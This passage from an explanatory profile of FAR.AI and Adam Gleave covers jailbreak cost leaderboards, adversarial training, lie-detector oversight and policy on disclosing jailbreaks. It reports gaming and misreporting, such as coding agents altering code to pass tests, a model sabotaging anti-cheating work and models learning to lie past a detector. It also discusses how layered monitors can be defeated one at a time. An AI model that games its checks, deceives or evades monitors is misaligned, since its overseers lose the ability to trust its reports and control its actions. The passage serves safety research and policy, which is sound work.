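Adversarial training helped much more consistently. Larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it, and often resisted kinds of attack they had not trained on better than smaller models did. But each example takes more computing to process in a larger model, so smaller models gained more from the same amount of computing.

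The 2025 version of the study asked what happens if both sides keep spending. Let $D$ be the computing that the defender puts into adversarial training, and $A$ the computing that an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate. Over the range tested, the relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{k}, \qquad k < 1$$

If $k$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would raise the compute needed for an attack by only about 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain on the defender. Attackers had this advantage at every model size. Larger models did start from a better position, because devoting the same share of compute to defence made them harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think that attacking sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute than defending them. That is an extrapolation, and if $k$ stays below 1, attackers could still overcome the larger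 models' better starting position by increasing their compute at the same rate as defenders.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, applies the idea of an attacker's cost to the safeguards on commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical requests that have hardly any legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests.

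The team then combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 fixed attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 of the combinations, and the other 1,000 were random. The team tried every attack on a few goals in each area and ran only the promising ones on the full set of goals. Automated graders decided whether an answer gave detailed, relevant help. On 600 answers that people had also judged, the graders rarely counted a failure as a success (2.3%) but missed almost a quarter of the real successes, so the counts below are probably too low.

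| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-chosen | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two prices are statistical lower bounds. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work, which implies a minimum cost for finding one that does, if any exist. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

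FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), slightly overstates the reach of the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as working in every area tested. The technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one area, and the expert-chosen attacks produced no jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. The cheapest area was cyberattacks, at $24.

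Along with the results, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if nobody can use the listed techniques, or combinations that are easy to find, to get reliable practical help in the five areas. The standard relies entirely on defences that some developers already use, so failing it means that a developer has left out protection its competitors have. Passing shows much less, because the attacks are fixed and the standard leaves out adaptive ones, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. The team left these for later versions because they cost too much to run at this scale.

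KataGo shows why that omission matters. It had learned to beat the original adversary almost every time, so anyone who tested it only against that adversary would have thought the problem was fixed. Another team has since reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his red-teamers can usually find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models, but it takes them weeks.

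Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, includes tests of 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Single attempts to bypass the safeguards of the newer Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate on chemical weapons was 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be about 69% at a rate of 5.7% and about 25% at 1.4%. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict the zeros on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but they suggest that a model with a zero there may still fail other tests.

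### Effort or capability?

The four models on the leaderboard were all their developers' flagships, yet the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. General capability is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that his team had broken every leading model it tried, but that dedicated engineering had made attacks much harder.

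The biology results are good evidence for this view. Among the expert-chosen attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. A general gain in capability should have reduced the numbers in every area. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, where their early voluntary commitments were concentrated, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. It also helps that the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry. The two strongest models on the leaderboard come from developers that had been improving layered safeguards since mid-2025.

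### Why Gleave changed his mind

The titles of Gleave's interviews on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution reflect the change fairly well. He appeared in *Exploitable by Default* in March 2024 and in *Full-Stack AI Safety*, whose subtitle suggests that layered defences might work, in September 2025. By the time of the leaderboard, he had come to think that defenders have the advantage.

Besides the difficulty of keeping a model helpful throughout a long conversation, Gleave points to the number of different defences that an attacker now has to get past. Even a jailbroken model tends to state what it is about to do in its written reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. If he could have only one defence, he would choose a monitor that reads the whole conversation, with the model made to reason in writing. Developers can also leave a safety margin by refusing some borderline requests. Once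 they discover a jailbreak, they can retrain the filters quickly and cheaply without changing the main model, so an attacker who uses a jailbreak widely is likely to lose it.

None of these defences was available to KataGo. A Go program has to move on every turn, even in a doubtful position, with no second system to stop a bad move, and one blunder can lose the game. KataGo's weights also stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it. The change of mind is therefore compatible with the Go results. Nobody has shown how to make a single network reliably robust, and the progress with language models has come largely from the safeguards developers put around the network and from how fast they can repair it.

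Gleave still thinks a persistent, well-funded expert can beat the best safeguards. Layers of defense are less independent than they look if they rely on the same signals inside the model, and in 2025 a FAR.AI attack called STACK got through layered filters that had stopped conventional attacks. His optimism also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without outside filters or monitors. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, and plans to add them in version 1.1. It already tests every leading open-weight release, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one.

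## What risks does Gleave see, and how does FAR.AI try to reduce them?

The attempts to make KataGo lose and to jailbreak Grok were deliberate, but Gleave worries more that ordinary training can do similar damage without an attacker. FAR.AI made this case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay that explains much of its work since.

### When training exploits the overseer

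Most plans for getting an advanced AI system to do what people want rely on a helper system, such as a reward model that scores the main system's answers or a tool that inspects the main system for hidden faults. FAR.AI argues that these helpers will probably have exploitable errors, because no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial job is known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. Training the main system to get high scores from a helper may therefore teach it to exploit the helper's errors instead of doing its job.

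The search can be quite crude. The KataGo adversary started from random weights. Language reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and one robot learned to fool its human judges by appearing to grasp an object.

FAR.AI subjectively rated five approaches by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper.

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
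| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people judge answers, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only to audit the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is fairly safe because it doesn't reward the model for fooling anyone, but it only reaches roughly human ability. Auditing tools share this advantage only as long as developers don't retrain the models that fail. When a very expensive model fails its audit, the developer is likely to adjust the training and try again, and each retry is another chance to get a model that passes by fooling the audit.

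The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI (AI that remakes much of the economy), 45% that they solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never do. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. There is therefore an 80% chance that the helpers are still vulnerable when transformative AI arrives, so FAR.AI favoured "fault-tolerant" methods, which are meant to keep the helpers' errors from doing much harm. Developers could prevent the main system from querying its auditors, use several very different checks, or limit how far training moves a model from human examples.

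One critic, in the forum discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, thought the argument proved much less than it seemed to. The critic argued that developers keep collecting human judgements during training, so if the model exploits an error in the reward model, people mark down the bad answers and the reward model improves. A fragile reward model then only means that training needs more human data, and developers already have commercial reasons to fix that. The critic also saw nothing dangerous in a model that had learned to produce gibberish.

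Gleave agreed with much of this. He thought enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but that the amount of data needed might grow exponentially if people had to correct most errors one at a time. Correction also fails on tasks too complicated for people to judge, which is where developers most need AI helpers. And he worried that a model rewarded for bad behaviour, even briefly, might respond to later correction by getting better at hiding it. He suggested rewinding the model to an earlier checkpoint whenever people correct the reward model, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from the error. This would require more data, and the extra amount would be a measure of the disadvantage of poor robustness.

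The critic's argument is stronger for tasks that people can check easily, but later evidence supports Gleave's view that the failures are not harmless. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) described coding agents that altered code to pass tests they should have failed, a problem that persisted despite considerable effort by developers. Automated tests are a cruder overseer than a reward model, but researchers at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat them in this way also began sabotaging work that would have made cheating harder.

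### A lie detector as the overseer

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the argument on a lie detector. They first trained the detector, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activations, on a small set of answers that people had marked as truthful or deceptive. They then ran it over pairs of answers, one true and one false. An expensive labeller who prefers the truth scored the answers it flagged, and a cheap labeller who falls for plausible lies scored the rest. They used the resulting preferences to train a reward model, which they then used to train the language model.

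The researchers simulated both labellers. A lie that the detector misses scores 2, a true answer scores 1 and a lie that it catches scores −1. Under the usual preference formula, an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a detected one about 12%. The language model therefore still does best by lying, provided the detector misses the lie. In one training set-up, where the model learned from its own trials, it ended up lying in over 85% of its answers, compared with under 25% when it learned from a fixed set of answers.

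In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Gleave, repeated the exercise on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights). They let training move each model about equally far from its starting point. With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in its data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

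The trend is encouraging, since larger models might have become better at finding the detector's blind spots. The 14% figure is less encouraging. If the trained model had kept telling the same sorts of lies as those in the data, at most 1% of its answers could have been undetected lies. Some of the gap may come from differences between the model's own wording and the prepared examples, but we would also expect a gap if FAR.AI's argument is right.

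Detectors trained on datasets that didn't match the main task let through no more lies than before, but they flagged far more honest answers. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, the share of honest answers flagged rose from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 14% for the large Llama model, and from 1.9% to between 43% and 67% for Qwen. An expensive labeller has to review every flagged answer, so the method would then save little money. The team also tried rejecting flagged answers without using the expensive labeller. This worked about as well, but only while the detector rarely flagged honest answers.

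The test is rather artificial. As Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, every lie contradicts something in the conversation, so a monitor that just reads the text would do better than their detector. They have not yet tested models that reason in writing before answering.

### How Gleave's view of the risk has changed

In August 2019, when Gleave was a doctoral student, he gave rough odds on whether AI safety work would matter in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He put about 10% on safety being so hard that current work would probably make no difference, 20–30% on the problem more or less solving itself, and the remaining 60–70% on a middle range where the work might matter. He found the standard arguments for catastrophe incomplete, saying that a hostile AI would have to outsmart all of humanity, rather than one person, and that humanity would know a lot about how it worked.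 He said he would be more worried if he saw signs of an arms race or evidence that some of the more speculative technical problems were real.

Deception and cheating have both since appeared to some extent. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025 that he had hoped they never would, though people had predicted them as far back as ten years earlier. He added that simple safety training had also worked surprisingly well. His main fear was that developers would cut corners. They tended to build safeguards only when a dangerous model was nearly ready for release, which left little margin for surprises. FAR.AI had just had a small surprise itself, when a model it was training to hide its abilities began calling itself "Stein", a name that appeared nowhere in the training data.

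In the same interview he divided future AI into three tiers.

| Tier | Example | Gleave's estimate in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful tools | Doing much of an expert's work in finding a software flaw | Already here for persuasion; one to two years for cyberattacks |
| Powerful agents | Carrying out a whole cyberattack alone, as well as the best human testers | Five to seven years, possibly two or three |
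| Powerful organisations | Doing everything that a medium-sized company does | About 14 years, possibly five |

Gleave expects a long gap before the last tier because AI's skills are uneven. An all-AI company would have to compete with people who also use AI, so it would need to be good at nearly everything that matters in running one. Gleave compared current models to brilliant graduates who never get past their first day at work, because they don't keep learning on the job. The middle estimate already looks too slow, since by summer 2026 the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, was describing leading models as capable of elite cyberattacks.

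Labenz also asked about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose control of their future as AI takes over the economy, without any revolt. Gleave thinks a partial version is likely. He compared people in such a world to a European nobleman's third son, who lives very comfortably but decides little. He doubts that people would lose everything, because a slow loss gives them time to react. For example, AI-written job applications had already forced FAR.AI to use AI to screen them. If that led to worse hires, employers could turn to trial work or charge a dollar per application. This argument is persuasive for harms that people notice and still have the power to correct, but Gleave admits that nothing in the structure of such an economy would guarantee them that power.

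The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had told Labenz that layered defences would at best help for a while, since they would all fail together once AI systems were clever enough to wait until they could win. Gleave replied that layers work if they are independent. An attack that beats each of three independent layers 1% of the time beats all three once in a million tries. But an attacker who learns which layer stopped each attempt can defeat the layers one at a time, in roughly 300 tries. Gleave also doubted that many AI systems could coordinate a long wait without giving any warning, particularly if researchers deliberately trained some of them to attack and watched what they could do. His argument is strongest for a single system that gets few attempts. He was less confident about a company running thousands of agents with few internal checks.

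By December 2025 Gleave was sorting the risks into misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing goals nobody intended) and destabilisation (the combined effect of millions of systems acting at once). Several companies had models near the frontier, and people with bad intentions would pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so improving the best-defended model does little to prevent misuse. As Gleave put it, "We're only as safe as the least safe model." He wanted companies to compete on safety, and thought many customers would accept a slightly less capable model that didn't lie about finishing its work, if they could tell which model that was. In 2026, according to Labenz's summary for The Cognitive Revolution, he and Gleave agreed that most of the current risk is man-made and comes from the potential for reckless racing between developers.

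### From research to common practice

FAR.AI's strategy follows from the view that known remedies often go unused. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that safety organisations tend to develop an idea, pass the baton and find nobody there to take it. FAR.AI tries to run the whole distance, in five stages:

- **Foundational research** produces the idea, such as the 2025 lie-detector method.
- **Field-building** gets other researchers working on a problem. FAR.AI ran a conference on AI control, a field pioneered by Redwood Research that designs checks to work even if a model is trying to get round them.
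- **Applied research** tests the idea at close to full scale, as the 405-billion-parameter experiments did.
- **Adoption** means getting developers and governments to use the results, for example through FAR.AI's tests of OpenAI's models before release.
- **Incentives** give developers a reason to spend money on safety. The AI Security Leaderboard does this by ranking their safeguards in public.

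Gleave hoped to use the lie detector to train well-known open models to be more honest without losing quality, then persuade companies to copy the method, and then ask governments to require something at least as good. The 2026 results fall some way short of that. A developer without closely matched training data could end up paying people to review a large number of honest answers.

FAR.AI's best-known field-building effort is the Alignment Workshop, which it first held in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and now usually holds three times a year. The workshop brings together academics, decision-makers at AI companies and staff from government safety institutes. The largest so far, in San Diego in December 2025, drew more than 300 people. More than 200 attended in London in March 2026, and nearly 200 in Seoul in July. The common theme in Seoul was the need for reliable measurements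 and enforceable standards, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

FAR.AI also runs narrower events. In 2025, it brought more than 150 researchers and policymakers to Washington for a conference on technical ideas for AI policy, organised with three think tanks. Congressman Bill Foster presented a bill requiring chips to report their location, which would make them harder to smuggle. A European edition will follow in Brussels in February 2027, six months after the EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers. In 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on ways for outsiders to verify how a developer trained and deployed a system.

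There is little evidence that these events change anything. FAR.AI publishes attendance figures, talks and summaries, which show the events' reach but not their effects. One of the few outside accounts is *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), by a newcomer who learned from the London event but warns that these are one person's impressions of one workshop. Better evidence would be joint projects or policies that began at a workshop and would not have happened otherwise. Foster's bill does not qualify, because it was his own idea. Such a link is hard to establish for any conference.

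### Reporting a jailbreak

Gleave's most detailed policy proposals concern what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. When he and Rich Barton-Cooper made them in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a reward programme and sign a secrecy agreement that had no end date and covered even flaws the company had fixed. It was unclear whether a researcher could warn a second company whose model had the same flaw. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he got an automated reply. His email had included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

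Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. Secrecy agreements should cover the exact prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should be able to tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Developers should publish the rubric they use to judge severity, and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. They should accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm. They should also share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

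In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and government body at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned. Separately, Gleave wants developers to report the results of safety tests run both before and after they apply safeguards. The earlier results show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and comparing them with the later ones shows how much the safeguards help.

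Google has rejected disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons, and found no way to describe an attack method and no promise that anyone would act. The underlying model does take a long time to fix, but developers can update the filters around it much sooner, so slow repairs are a poor reason to refuse reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, because a written record of a known danger could help someone suing the company.

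### Ranking the companies it works for

OpenAI, a FAR.AI client, shared first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Every model faced the same fixed attacks, which limits the room for favouritism. However, a client may already have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI reported to it privately. Its model would then do better against FAR.AI's style of attack than against someone else's, even if the scoring were honest. Publishing which developers pay for testing, and how much, would help outsiders judge the results.

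Gleave has addressed a version of this conflict. When Labenz asked in 2025 whether FAR.AI might become a private regulator, he said it was on good terms with companies and governments because it had no "hard power" over them, and that an oversight role would weaken its ability to bring people together. He was open to moving such work, or the events, into a separate organisation. A bad public ranking on the leaderboard is still a form of pressure, even though the leaderboard gives FAR.AI no legal power. Gleave has shown some willingness to annoy a client, OpenAI, in his essay with Barton-Cooper, which criticises the company's secrecy agreements and its initial support for a bill that would have limited developers' liability.

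Publishing weaknesses is also risky. If attackers seek out the weakest model, as Gleave says they do, a public ranking helps them find it. He and Barton-Cooper oppose releasing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has had time to fix it. They also point out that secrecy hasn't kept the techniques from dangerous people, since Boko Haram is reportedly training its members to jailbreak models. Delaying publication works when the developer can fix the model centrally, but it does much less for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

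Donors can also affect which projects grow without asking for a particular result. Gleave said in 2025 that FAR.AI had secured funding for several years and planned to double in size within 12 to 18 months, but was still looking for money in a few areas outside its major donors' priorities.
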